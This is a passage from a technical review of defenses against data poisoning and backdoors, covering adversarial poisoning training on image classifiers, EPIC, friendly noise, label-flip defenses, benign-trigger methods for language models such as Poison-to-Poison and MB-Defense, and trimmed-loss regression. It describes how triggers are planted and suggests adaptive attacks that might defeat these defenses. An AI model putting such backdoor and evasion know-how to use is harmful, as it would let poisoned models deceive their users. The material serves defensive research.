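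The objective doesn't directly penalise the match between the gradients. Because Δ_t is zero in gradient matching, the target's term is the ordinary loss on an unaltered image, which any training procedure would include. The only difference from ordinary training is that the other images have perturbations the model hasn't seen before. Perturbations that take less compute to make might therefore protect the model just as well.

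### How the defended model treats poison

The researchers compared how defended and undefended networks represent the poison internally. They projected the images onto the direction that best separates the target's class from the class the attacker wants, and plotted the network's confidence in the target's class as height.

In the undefended network, the poison clustered on the side of its own class farthest from the target. The decision boundary shifted, and the target moved a long way, into the wrong class. In the defended network, the poison still formed a cluster, but the boundary stayed where it was. The network treated the poisoned images as mislabeled members of the target's class.

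If that happens in general, the defense turns clean-label poison into something like ordinary labelling errors. A network can learn a few hundred mislabelled images as exceptions and still classify the rest of the class correctly. The defended networks were also less overconfident on clean images, whether or not anyone had attacked them. However, these plots show individual cases and don't establish that the change in representation stops the attack.

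### Results against targeted attacks

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, the poison fraction was 1% and ε was 16. In each of 20 trials, the researchers drew a new target at random, made new poison and trained a new network. An early workshop version of *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* gives the success rates below, with standard errors in brackets. The defender used s = 0.75 against targeted attacks and s = 0.5 against backdoors.

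| Attack | How the victim trains | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% (±6.7) | 0% (±5.6) |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 75% (±9.7) | 0% (±5.6) |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% (±5.6) | 10% (±6.7) |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% (±5.6) | 15% (±8.0) |
| Convex Polytope | Transfer | 90% (±10.0) | 40% (±16.3) |
| Patch backdoor | From scratch | 87.4% (±2.2) | 12.9% (±4.6) |
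| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% (±5.7) | 24.8% (±6.8) |

In transfer learning, the victim takes a pretrained network and trains only its last layer on the poisoned data. In fine-tuning, the other layers can change too. Poison Frogs gives poisoned images almost the same internal representation as the target. The two Polytope attacks surround the target with poison in representation space, so that any boundary that encloses the poison also encloses the target. In these tests, the pretrained network was also defended, and the attacker had full knowledge of it.

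The fall from 90% to 0% is far too large to be chance, but 20 trials can't establish that the true success rate is zero. An attack with a 14% success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing in all 20. A sample of 20 random targets could also miss any rare targets that are still as easy to attack as those on which Xu and colleagues saw gradient matching succeed every time.

MetaPoison's success rate fell from 69.5% to 10% in the full paper. The evidence there is thinner because the researchers used ten existing poisoned datasets instead of making new poison with the defense in mind. But MetaPoison is far too slow to run inside every batch, so the defender was probably simulating a different attack during training. If so, the result suggests that the protection extends to attacks the model wasn't trained against.

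### What the protection costs

Training from scratch took about 16 times as long with the defense, more than four hours instead of under 16 minutes. In the transfer setting, training took about five times as long. At s = 0.75, clean accuracy in that setting fell from 91.97% to 88.64%, and 10% of attacks still succeeded. Two filtering defenses reduced attack success to 0% there and lost less accuracy.

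Filters have an advantage in transfer learning because the attacker has to place the poison near the target in a fixed representation, where its neighbours belong to another class. Deep k-NN, for example, removes an image if its label disagrees with the labels of most of its nearest neighbours. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) found that Deep k-NN caught 431 of the 500 poisoned images in a Bullseye Polytope attack. When the model was trained from scratch and the attack was gradient matching, Deep k-NN caught 31 poisoned images and also removed 464 clean ones.

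When models were trained from scratch in the 2021 comparison, adversarial poisoning training gave much stronger protection than the filters, even though the researchers had told the filters exactly how many poisoned images to look for, which no real defender would know. Differentially private training and ordinary adversarial training could also stop the attack, but only with a much larger loss of accuracy.

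Two later papers reran the defense and compared it with their own methods, which need less compute. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) introduces EPIC, which discards training images whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) adds noise to every training image. The results below are for gradient matching against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and give attack success followed by clean accuracy, in percent. The EPIC results use its mildest setting.

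| Defense | ε = 8, 40 epochs | ε = 16, 40 epochs | ε = 16, 80 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 92.48 | 90 / 92.01 | 75 / 93.50 |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.25 | 4 / 91.48 | 35 / 91.21 | 15 / 93.27 |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.5 | 1 / 90.67 | 10 / 90.58 | 10 / 92.83 |
| Adversarial poisoning, s = 0.75 | 0 / 87.97 | 0 / 87.97 | 0 / 91.29 |
| EPIC | 2.7 / 90.92 | 10 / 91.15 | 0 / 90.04 |
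| Friendly and random noise | – | – | 0 / 91.52 |
| Differentially private training | 2 / 70.34 | – | 5 / 75.70 |
| Deep k-NN | 21 / 91.86 | – | 75 / 93.72 |

The first two columns are from the EPIC paper and the third is from the paper on noise. The value of s matters. At ε = 16, poisoning a quarter of each batch still lets a sizeable minority of attacks succeed, while poisoning three quarters stops them all but lowers accuracy by between two and four points. The figure of 87.97% appears for both budgets, so one of the two entries may not be a separate measurement.

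EPIC and the noise defense match this protection in much less time. At 80 epochs, adversarial poisoning training with s = 0.75 took four and a half hours, while EPIC took 48 minutes and the noise defense took 37. The gap in accuracy is larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports that adversarial poisoning training with s = 0.5 cut the success of Bullseye Polytope on this dataset from 40% to 0%, but reduced accuracy from 61.80% to 53.54% and took seven hours instead of one. EPIC also cut the attack's success to 0%, with 57.50% accuracy and no extra time. That test covered only ten poisoned datasets.

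The evidence on how ordinary adversarial training compares is less clear than the 2021 results suggest. In the paper on noise, gradient matching still succeeded 60% of the time against it, and the model's accuracy was 92.03%. Hong and colleagues, using seven PGD steps and a budget of 4, found 2% success and 66.5% accuracy. The accuracies differ so much that the two groups can hardly have tested comparable versions of the defense. In transfer learning, Hong and colleagues found that the defense did nothing against Bullseye Polytope, which still succeeded 96% of the time. They suspect that the poisoned images are already adversarial examples, so the defender's search adds little to them.

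### Patch backdoors

A backdoor that uses a small patch is simpler to simulate, because the defender doesn't need to match gradients. The defender pastes the same patch onto the poison group and the target group, then trains on both with their true labels. The patch then appears on images of many classes, so it doesn't help the model predict any one of them. Ordinary adversarial training with pixel changes often makes patch triggers more effective, and this method addresses that weakness.

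With random patches and s = 0.5, the attack success rate fell from 87.4% to 12.9%. Pasting in patches cut from other images worked best. Searching for the patch that most fools the current model, as adversarial training would suggest, helped little, possibly because the search keeps producing patterns tailored to that model. Patches cut from photographs vary widely and are more likely to include something that resembles the attacker's trigger.

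The defense was less effective against Hidden Trigger Backdoor, a clean-label attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker instead alters images of one class so that the network represents them similarly to triggered images from another class. The defense reduced the attack's success rate from 55.6% to 24.8%.

Neither of the 2022 papers reports testing adversarial poisoning training against Sleeper Agent, an attack that uses gradient matching to create a backdoor and works on networks trained from scratch. This would have been a demanding test, since Sleeper Agent was also hard for the newer defenses to stop. In the noise paper's main comparison, it succeeded 83.48% of the time on undefended models and still 21.52% of the time against the noise defense.

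### What the adaptive attack tested

Poison made on an ordinary surrogate does very badly against this defense, but the researchers give that result little weight. They point out that almost any change to the victim's training, such as a new learning rate or different data augmentation, would have a similar effect because it would make the attacker's estimate of the target gradient wrong.

Deep k-NN, for example, made almost no difference in either of the 2022 papers. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, however, gradient matching's success rate fell from 65% to 3% after the filter removed 31 of the 500 poisoned images. *SAGE* reports a fall from 75% to 10% at ε = 8 after Deep k-NN removed only 19. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* argues that a small number of the poisoned images cause most of the attack's effect, so the filter may have caught those. But clean accuracy also dropped by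 five or six points in both tests, and removing 1% of the data or less can't account for that. A difference in how the researchers trained the models is a more likely explanation, and it may have weakened the poison too.

In its own tests, the 2021 team therefore used an attacker who knows the defense, wherever the attack allowed it. This attacker trains the surrogate using adversarial poisoning training with the victim's settings, then makes poison on it as usual. This makes the surrogate's gradients much more similar to those of the victim's model. The fall from 90% to 0% was measured against this stronger attacker, so it is better evidence than most of the later comparisons.

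The team also tried simulating the defender's perturbations while optimising the poison, much as *Witches' Brew* overcame random cropping and flipping by simulating them. This weakened the attack because the perturbations made the gradients too erratic for the attacker to follow. The researchers call this gradient masking and note that it also hampers attacks on finished models. Since the difficulty was in optimising the poison, a better one could still exist.

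*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adapts gradient matching to victims who use ordinary adversarial training. As in the 2021 test, the attacker starts from a surrogate that has undergone the same adversarial training. The attacker then matches the target gradient with the gradients of the poisoned images after the defender has perturbed them, because those gradients update the victim's parameters. A similar attack on adversarial poisoning training would have to predict perturbations that depend on which other images are in the same batch. Averaging over many simulated batches and several surrogates might solve this problem, but it would take much more computation. The 2021 evaluation doesn't rule out that such an attack would work.

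Several other conditions remain largely untested. The 2021 paper varies the poison fraction up to 10%, but it doesn't examine an attacker whose perturbation budget is well above the one the defender simulates. Almost all the evidence comes from CIFAR-10. The choice of simulated attack also matters. Hong and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could overfit to the poison used in training and remain vulnerable to other kinds. They didn't test this, and their comparison used ordinary adversarial training instead. Convex Polytope attacks still succeeded 40% of the time, which shows that protection varies considerably between attacks, although the margin of error is wide.

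### Later work

Adversarial poisoning training has had little direct follow-up, and no published attack up to late 2026 seems to have been designed to break it. The two re-tests from 2022 used gradient matching poison that did not account for the defense, so they confirm that it works against an attacker who is unaware of it but provide little evidence about one who is aware. *SAGE*, published in October 2026, tested gradient matching against five defenses, but not this one. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most training-time defenses remain largely ineffective against clean-label poison, but it mainly discusses losses from research on noisy labels, which work quite differently from adversarial poisoning training.

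The two rival methods from 2022 are the closest thing to successors, and both try to disrupt gradient matching without simulating it. EPIC relies on the observation that each effective poisoned image starts with a gradient typical of its own class and drifts towards the target's gradient by its own route, so for a while it resembles neither its class nor the other poisoned images. After a warm-up period, EPIC selects a set of representative images in each class, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and discards any representative that attracts no others. It repeats this every few epochs. An attacker could try to make poisoned images that drift together, which the paper suggests would take a prohibitive amount of computation but doesn't test.

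The noise defense is closer in spirit to adversarial training, but reverses the search. After five epochs of training, the defender looks for the largest perturbation e of each image that leaves the model's prediction almost unchanged:

$$\min_{\lVert e\rVert_\infty \le \zeta} \; D_{KL}\big(F(x_i+e,\theta)\,\big\Vert\,F(x_i,\theta)\big) - \lambda\,\lVert e\rVert_2$$

The first term measures how far the predicted probabilities move, the second rewards large perturbations, and λ balances the two. The limit ζ is 16. The defender computes this "friendly" noise once, keeps it for the rest of training and adds fresh random noise in every epoch.

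The paper's separate tests of the two ingredients weaken the case for both defenses. Friendly noise alone left gradient matching with a 10% success rate. Uniform random noise alone, with a limit of 32, reduced it to 0% at 91.61% accuracy, which is as good as anything else in the comparison and requires no search. Tao and colleagues had found that random noise barely helped against availability attacks, where every image carries poison. Gradient matching is much more fragile, and random noise is apparently enough to disrupt it if the attacker hasn't prepared for it.

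Adversarial poisoning training holds the success rate of ready-made poison to 0%, but this doesn't show that a defense needs to simulate the attack. Any advantage it has over other defenses would have to appear against attackers who know the defense, and no one has compared the methods against such attackers. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* tested its own defense against an attacker who knew about it and included samples of its noise while making Sleeper Agent poison. The attack's success rate rose from 21.52% to about 31%, a difference within the margin of error for 24 datasets.

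Models can also be trained against simulated poison in the labels instead of the pixels. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025), a simulated attacker flips the labels of the most influential training examples while the model learns to recover from the changes.

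## Can a defender plant false labels and triggers of its own?

Defenders simulate image poison by making small, continuous changes to pixels. Labels and words can't be changed gradually, so defenders simulate label poisoning by flipping labels, and text backdoors by planting triggers whose effect they control. In published tests, planted triggers have often cut attack success to a few per cent, but they can also make a model more vulnerable. Nobody appears to have tested these methods against an attacker who expected them.

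### Flipping labels during training

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* introduces FLORAL, which defends a support vector machine (SVM) against an attacker who flips training labels to lower its accuracy. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, an SVM classifies an input x by a weighted vote of the training examples:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j\, y_j\, k(x, x_j) + b\Big)$$

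The kernel k is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for dissimilar ones, so nearby examples have the most influence, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights λ_j, each between 0 and a limit C. Examples that the classifier labels correctly by a clear margin get a weight of 0. The others, called support vectors, lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and only they determine its position.

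FLORAL treats training as a game between a leader and a follower. The model leads by committing to its weights, and a simulated attacker responds by flipping the labels that matter most. Each round has five steps:

1. The defender ranks the training examples by weight and takes the top B.
2. The defender picks k of these at random and flips their labels. In the experiments, B was 2k.
3. Using the flipped labels ỹ, the defender moves every weight a small step against the gradient of the SVM's objective, which for example i is ỹ_i Σ_j λ_j ỹ_j k(x_i, x_j) − 1. An example gains weight if the current vote for its label is weak and loses weight if the vote is strong.
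4. The defender shifts the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the SVM's constraints: each must lie between 0 and C, and the two classes must have equal total weight.
5. The defender restores the labels and starts again with the new weights.

The inner loop of ordinary adversarial training maximises the model's loss. The simulated attacker doesn't, because that would mean flipping the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary, and such flips are easy to spot and do an SVM comparatively little harm. Training provably settles at an equilibrium of the game if it starts close enough to one and the steps are small, but the proof doesn't bound how much damage real poison can do.

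The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Moon is a synthetic dataset with 500 training points that form two interlocking crescents. IMDB has 20,000 training film reviews, which the model must classify as positive or negative. The neural network in the last column is a small one for Moon and the language model RoBERTa for IMDB.

| Data | Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Neural network |
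|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 |
| Moon | 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 92.6 |
| Moon | 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.5 |
| Moon | 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 |
| Moon | 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 |
| Moon | 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 |
| IMDB | None | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| IMDB | 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| IMDB | 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| IMDB | 30% | 88.0 | 87.9 | 83.6 |
| IMDB | 35% | 87.1 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
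| IMDB | 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

On the Moon dataset, FLORAL's accuracy is about nine points higher than the plain SVM's when the attacker flips 15% or 20% of the labels. Much of that gap opens late in training. With 15% of labels flipped, the plain SVM's accuracy peaked at 89.2% and then fell to 82.3%, but a defender without clean test data wouldn't know when to stop training to keep the higher accuracy. A neural network with ordinary adversarial training still had 85.3% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped, but only 65.5% with 25% flipped.

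FLORAL's lead on IMDB is much larger over RoBERTa than over the plain SVM, which it beats by half a point at most. FLORAL and the plain SVM are both SVMs that worked on embeddings, the lists of 768 numbers with which a fine-tuned RoBERTa represents each review. Nearly all of FLORAL's advantage over RoBERTa therefore comes from putting an SVM on top of fixed embeddings. From the paper's description, RoBERTa appears to have learned these embeddings from clean labels, in which case both SVMs benefited from information that a real victim wouldn't have.

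FLORAL also reversed 25% to 35% of the attacker's label flips on the Moon dataset. This is probably because a mislabelled point usually sits on the wrong side of the boundary, where an SVM gives it a high weight, so the simulated attacker often selects it and flips its label. With only two classes, that flip restores the correct label.

The defender doesn't need to know which labels are false but must choose k. Small values worked best on clean data and larger ones on heavily poisoned data, and the main Moon comparison used whichever value performed best. The researchers also tested three published attacks that FLORAL doesn't simulate. With 25% of Moon's labels flipped, FLORAL outscored the plain SVM 82.4% to 72.2% against alfa-tilt, 76.3% to 75.0% against alfa, and 90.3% to 82.2% against LFA. A filter that relabels points to match their neighbours did slightly better than FLORAL against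 LFA, the attack the filter was designed for, and beat FLORAL by five points against alfa when the attacker flipped 10% of the labels.

None of these attackers accounted for FLORAL when preparing the poison. For the main Moon test, they flipped the labels of the points farthest from the boundary of a simple linear classifier, a kind of attack the paper itself describes as easy to distinguish. FLORAL leaves no trigger behind, so its planted labels create no obvious new way to attack the model. The model does lose some accuracy if the defender simulates too strong an attack on clean data.

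### Overriding a backdoor with a benign trigger

A defender can also plant a backdoor and use it as a defense. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Poison-to-Poison, which makes the model answer from a set of labels that the attacker never poisoned. Suppose a language model classifies reviews as negative (0) or positive (1), and an attacker has added examples that always pair a hidden trigger with "negative".

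1. The defender takes 20% to 30% of the training examples and adds a phrase of the defender's choice to each, the benign trigger.
2. The defender gives these examples alternative labels, 2 for negative and 3 for positive. With n classes, label i becomes i + n.
3. The model trains on the altered examples together with the original data, poison included.
4. In use, the defender adds the phrase to every input and accepts only the alternative labels, which translate back into "negative" and "positive".

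Mathematical answers and summaries have no fixed set of labels, so the defender puts a fixed prefix before the correct answer instead.

The theoretical argument for the method is weak. Let α be the probability that the model answers a triggered input with an alternative label, and let ε be the probability that this label is the counterpart of the attacker's target. If the model uses an original label instead, it gives the target with probability β. Then

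$$\text{attack success rate} = \alpha\,\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\,\beta$$

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the rate approaches zero because α approaches 1 and ε approaches 0. Training on the benign trigger gives a reason to expect α to approach 1, but making ε approach 0 is what a defense has to achieve, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

The experimental results are much stronger. The attacker usually poisoned 2% of the data, and the defender fine-tuned models of about 8 billion parameters with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and learns a small update to them. For each task, the table below gives percentage ranges across four to twelve combinations of attack and model. The last column compares accuracy with that of the undefended, poisoned model.

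| Task | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.3–100 | 0.3–13.8 | +0.1 to +2.5 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 96.9–100 | 2.7–19.7 | −3.1 to +0.9 |
| News topics (AG's News) | 92.1–99.1 | 0–2.0 | −2.4 to +0.7 |
| Questions in ten topics (Yahoo! Answers) | 92.4–98.2 | 3.2–7.7 | −3.2 to +0.5 |
| Maths problems (Ape210K) | 85.1–94.3 | 0–0.8 | −2.5 to +3.5 |
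| Hateful memes, trigger in the text | 98.5–100 | 7.7–19.4 | −1.7 to −1.1 |

For summaries, attack success fell from 95.6% to 0.2% on Qwen-3 and from 91.4% to 1.2% on DeepSeek-R1, with little change in quality. Some of the remaining successes on product reviews are probably ordinary mistakes, since the models also misclassify about 8% of clean reviews. Onion, a filter that deletes improbable words, did far worse than Poison-to-Poison when the trigger was a whole sentence. One such attack on film reviews still succeeded 94% of the time with Onion, compared with about 4% with Poison-to-Poison.

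The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target, but probably needs some clean data. If the examples reserved for the benign trigger include poison, the relabelling rule copies the attacker's false labels, and with them the backdoor, into the new set. The paper describes these examples in one place as collected online or written by a language model, and in another as a subset of the suspect data.

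The method doesn't erase the original backdoor, so the backdoor presumably still works whenever an input reaches the model without the defender's phrase. An attacker who learned the phrase before training could also poison the alternative labels directly. Zhao and colleagues didn't test such an attacker, though they warn that adversaries might exploit benign backdoors to build new attacks.

Another reason for caution is that Poison-to-Poison takes its relabelling scheme from PDB, a 2024 defense that also plants a protective backdoor and did not reliably stop attacks in a later test. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested PDB on three language models that classify film reviews. The average attack success rate was still 39.9% on Mistral-7B, 18.1% on Llama-3-8B and 39.0% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and one trigger worked every time on Mistral-7B. Poison-to-Poison may have fixed this problem,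 but no outside group seems to have checked.

### Merging triggers and then breaking them

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) present MB-Defense, a method in which the defender plants triggers and then removes them. It protects instruction tuning, which uses examples of instructions and good answers to teach a language model to follow instructions. The defender hopes that the model will handle the planted triggers and the attacker's trigger in much the same way internally, so that unlearning the planted ones also disables the attacker's.

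In the merging stage, the defender replaces 4% of the training data with its own poison. It uses four short strings, such as "mn" and "bb", each on 1% of the data and each paired with a fixed series of random words. For example, "bb" is paired with "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". The model then trains on all the data, including the attacker's poison.

In the breaking stage, the defender takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and adds each planted trigger to each of them. Further training minimises

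$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here x is a clean instruction, y is its correct answer, x_d is the same instruction with a planted trigger, and y_d is the series of random words. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which rises with its input. The first term is the usual loss. The second, with λ = 0.1, rewards the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability than the random words when the trigger is present.

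In the tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. That is a large share, but at 10% two of the four triggers worked less than 13% of the time on Qwen3-8B. The table shows attacks that make the model abusive. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 instructions, and each cell gives the percentage before and after the defense.

| Attacker's trigger | Attack success, Llama2-7B | Attack success, Qwen3-8B | Correct answers to clean instructions, Qwen3-8B |
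|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf" | 83.5 → 0.9 | 48.6 → 0.5 | 84.9 → 81.2 |
| A particular sentence structure | 96.3 → 0.0 | 87.6 → 0.0 | 83.5 → 78.0 |
| An irrelevant inserted sentence | 96.3 → 0.5 | 82.1 → 0.0 | 80.7 → 78.0 |
| The style of GPT-4o's rewriting | 83.5 → 0.0 | 60.6 → 0.0 | 78.0 → 76.6 |

When the attacker instead wanted the model to refuse every triggered request, no trigger worked more than 3.7% of the time after the defense. A natural phrase, "As my personal assistant," worked no better as a trigger. Fine-tuning on the same 128 clean examples without planted triggers removed the rewriting-style backdoor from Llama2-7B almost completely, but the other three still worked at least 80% of the time. The planted triggers therefore help against those three, but they also reduce quality. Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of instructions correctly after training on clean data, 9 to 14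 points more than the defended models in the table.

Kim and Lee chose 1% per trigger after comparing three amounts on Llama2-7B. With 0.1%, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 83.0% of the time and the inserted-sentence attack 42.2%. With 0.5%, these rates fell to 36.9% and 28.6%, and with 1%, both were close to zero. The other two attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time even with 0.1%.

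The number of planted triggers matters even more, and some choices can make the attack more successful. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the attacker's trigger "cf" worked 7.3% of the time without a defense and 78.9% of the time after a defense with six planted triggers. A single planted trigger raised the success of the sentence-structure attack from 43.6% to 99.1%, while two or four reduced it to zero. The suggested explanation for the failure with six is that the model learns to respond oddly to anything odd in the input. A real defender can't easily check whether the defense has strengthened the attack, because measuring the attack success rate requires the attacker's trigger.

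The planted answers also have to be strange. When the defender used ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse." instead of random words, Llama2-7B's accuracy fell to between 22% and 35% in the tests with abusive output, and three of the four attacks still worked more than half the time. The breaking stage penalises the planted answers, so if they resemble normal writing, it probably damages the model's normal writing too.

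### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

The evidence that triggers merge is mixed. Kim and Lee measured how each trigger shifts the model's last-layer activations, the numbers from which it computes the next word. They calculated how much of a planted trigger's shift lies in the two directions that best describe the attacker's shift. On average the share was 30% for abusive output and 38% for refusals, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. But harmless changes to the input sometimes overlapped just as much. In the test with abusive output, the meaningless string "zxfv" overlapped 46.5% with the "cf" attack, compared with 42.6% for the planted triggers. For triggers based on sentence structure or rewriting, the planted triggers overlapped more than a harmless paraphrase. Planted triggers also sometimes caused Qwen3-8B to refuse requests as the attacker intended, which suggests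 some merging.

Lin and colleagues had already reported a similar result in models that were poisoned before the defender received them. After they planted two triggers, inputs with the planted and hostile triggers clustered together in the last layer. They attribute this to overwriting, in which strong training on the planted answers makes the hostile trigger produce those answers too. Their defense adds a loss that pulls the planted triggers' activations together, then retrains the model to answer normally. On film reviews, average attack success fell to between 2.9% and 5.9% for the three models where PDB had worked poorly.

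*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants, though this knowledge is unnecessary if overwriting is the explanation. To remove a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, the defender plants another with the same purpose and then trains the model to refuse when the planted trigger appears. In the middle and later layers, backdoors of the same type changed the activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For some pairs of different types, it was 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers caution that similar outputs may account for part of this similarity. The defender must also first teach the model to give harmful answers when the planted trigger appears, which leaves a working backdoor behind if the removal step fails.

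As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to FLORAL, Poison-to-Poison or MB-Defense, or a failed replication of any of them. The obvious adaptive attack on the merging methods is to use poison whose internal effect differs from that of ordinary triggers, so that unlearning the planted triggers leaves it intact. A simpler attack uses several triggers at once. Iwahana and colleagues report that their method copes with multiple unknown backdoors, but Kim and Lee did not test that case. In their experiment, six planted triggers were enough to bring the backdoor back, so an attacker who adds a few triggers to the defender's four might do the same without knowing which strings the defender chose.

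## Does dropping the highest-loss examples remove the poison?

A defender using a trimmed loss fits the model, drops the examples with the highest loss, and refits the model on the rest. This works well against poison that contradicts the clean data, such as wrong labels, if the defender knows roughly how much poison there is. It does little against poison that the model fits easily, and careless trimming can discard so much good data that the model ends up worse than with no defense.

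### Fit, rank, refit

Suppose the defender wants to keep m of the N training examples. The trimmed loss is the total loss on the m examples that the model fits best:

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S|=m} \; \sum_{i\in S} \ell\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The defender has to find the parameters θ and the subset S together. Each is easy to find if the other is known, but the best combination is hard to compute even for linear models. Defenders therefore alternate between the two:

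1. Fit the model to all the data, or to a random subset.
2. Compute the loss on every example and rank the examples.
3. Keep the m examples with the lowest loss.
4. Refit the model to those and return to step 2, until the kept set stops changing.

An example dropped in one round can return in the next if the new model fits it better. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) traces the idea of dropping high-loss examples back to Legendre.

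Suppose a defender estimates the centre of the numbers 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, plus a poison at 30, by minimising the total squared error. The estimate is the mean, 13.33. The poison has a squared error of about 278, and the next largest, for the 9, is about 19. If the defender trims the point with the highest loss, the 30 is dropped and the mean of the rest is 10. Another round changes nothing, because the 30 still has the highest loss when all six are recomputed from the new estimate.

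Small changes to the example show how trimming fails. If the defender trims two points, they also drop the 9, and the estimate becomes 10.25. If the attacker adds a second 30 and the defender still trims only one point, the estimate is 13.33 again. If the single poison is 11.4 instead of 30, the plain mean is 10.23 and the 9 has the largest error. The defender therefore drops the 9, and the estimate rises to 10.48, further from 10 than the plain mean.

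Dropping the highest-loss examples misses the poison at 11.4, but that poison does little harm. When a model estimates only a single number, poison has to lie far from the other data to do much damage, so it can be identified by its high loss. This is not true of models with many parameters.

### TRIM

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced TRIM, a defense for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The training set contains n clean points and p poisoned ones. The attacker chooses the features and the response (the number to predict) of each poisoned point, within the range of the real data. The loss is the mean squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights, most often the one used in ridge regression or LASSO.

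TRIM starts from n random points and alternates as above until the loss stops falling. It must stop, because every round before the last lowers the loss and there are only finitely many subsets. In the experiments this took a few dozen rounds at most. However, TRIM may stop at a local minimum, where neither a new fit nor a new ranking lowers the loss but a very different subset would.

A guarantee holds for the global minimum, and its proof is short. Let θ̂ be the best trimmed solution and θ* the model the defender would have obtained from the clean data alone, without a penalty.

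- The n points that θ̂ keeps include at most p poisoned ones, so at least n − p of them are clean.
- The total squared error of θ̂ on those clean points can't exceed its total on all the points it keeps.
- That total can't exceed the total error of θ* on the n clean points, because the clean set was one of the subsets available.

Dividing by n − p gives

$$\text{MSE of } \hat\theta \text{ on } n-p \text{ clean points} \;\le\; \frac{n}{n-p}\;\times\;\text{MSE of } \theta^* \text{ on all clean points}$$

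With one poisoned point for every five clean ones, the factor is 1.25. The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's method or the distribution of the data. But it excludes up to p clean points, and the error on those can be arbitrarily large.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on regression models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, loan interest rates, and house prices. Their attacker solved the two-level problem for regression by adjusting features and responses together, and poisoned 4% to 20% of the data. At worst, the attack multiplied the mean squared error by 155.7. In the warfarin data, 20% poison changed the median patient's predicted dose by 139% under LASSO. TRIM kept the error of ridge regression and LASSO within 1% of its unpoisoned value in every case.

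Older methods did much worse. For ridge regression on house prices, the attack multiplied the error by 60. RANSAC, which fits random subsets of the data to find a model with few outliers, still left the error at 4.66 times its clean value. Huber regression, which penalises large errors linearly instead of quadratically, had more than three times the error of the undefended model. These methods are designed for obvious outliers, but the optimised poison resembled the real data.

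However, the results overstate how well TRIM works, because the attacker optimised the poison against ordinary regression rather than TRIM, and the researchers ran TRIM with the exact number of poisoned points as an input.

### How much to trim

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, tested how TRIM performs when the defender has to guess the fraction of poisoned data. They added 4% poison to the same three datasets and ran TRIM with assumed fractions from 0 to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right. Guessing too low left poison in the data, and guessing too high removed valid points that the model needed. A defender would normally tune this setting on held-out data, but that data may also be poisoned.

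Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of assumed poison fractions and compares the training error. The error falls steeply while each increase removes more poison, then almost levels off. iTrim chooses the fraction where it levels off. Across 26 datasets and seven kinds of regression model, iTrim did better than TRIM with a fixed guess of 14%. On the warfarin data, 2% poison had raised the median model's mean absolute error from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51.

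The bend is sharper when the poison is cruder. The attack in these tests takes points with extreme responses and moves each response to the opposite extreme, which gives the poisoned points very large errors. Huber regression on its own resisted this attack almost completely (8.40 on clean data, 8.46 on poisoned data), although it had failed badly against the optimised poison of Jagielski and colleagues. With subtler poison, the training error would probably fall gradually, without a clear bend.

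### Deep networks

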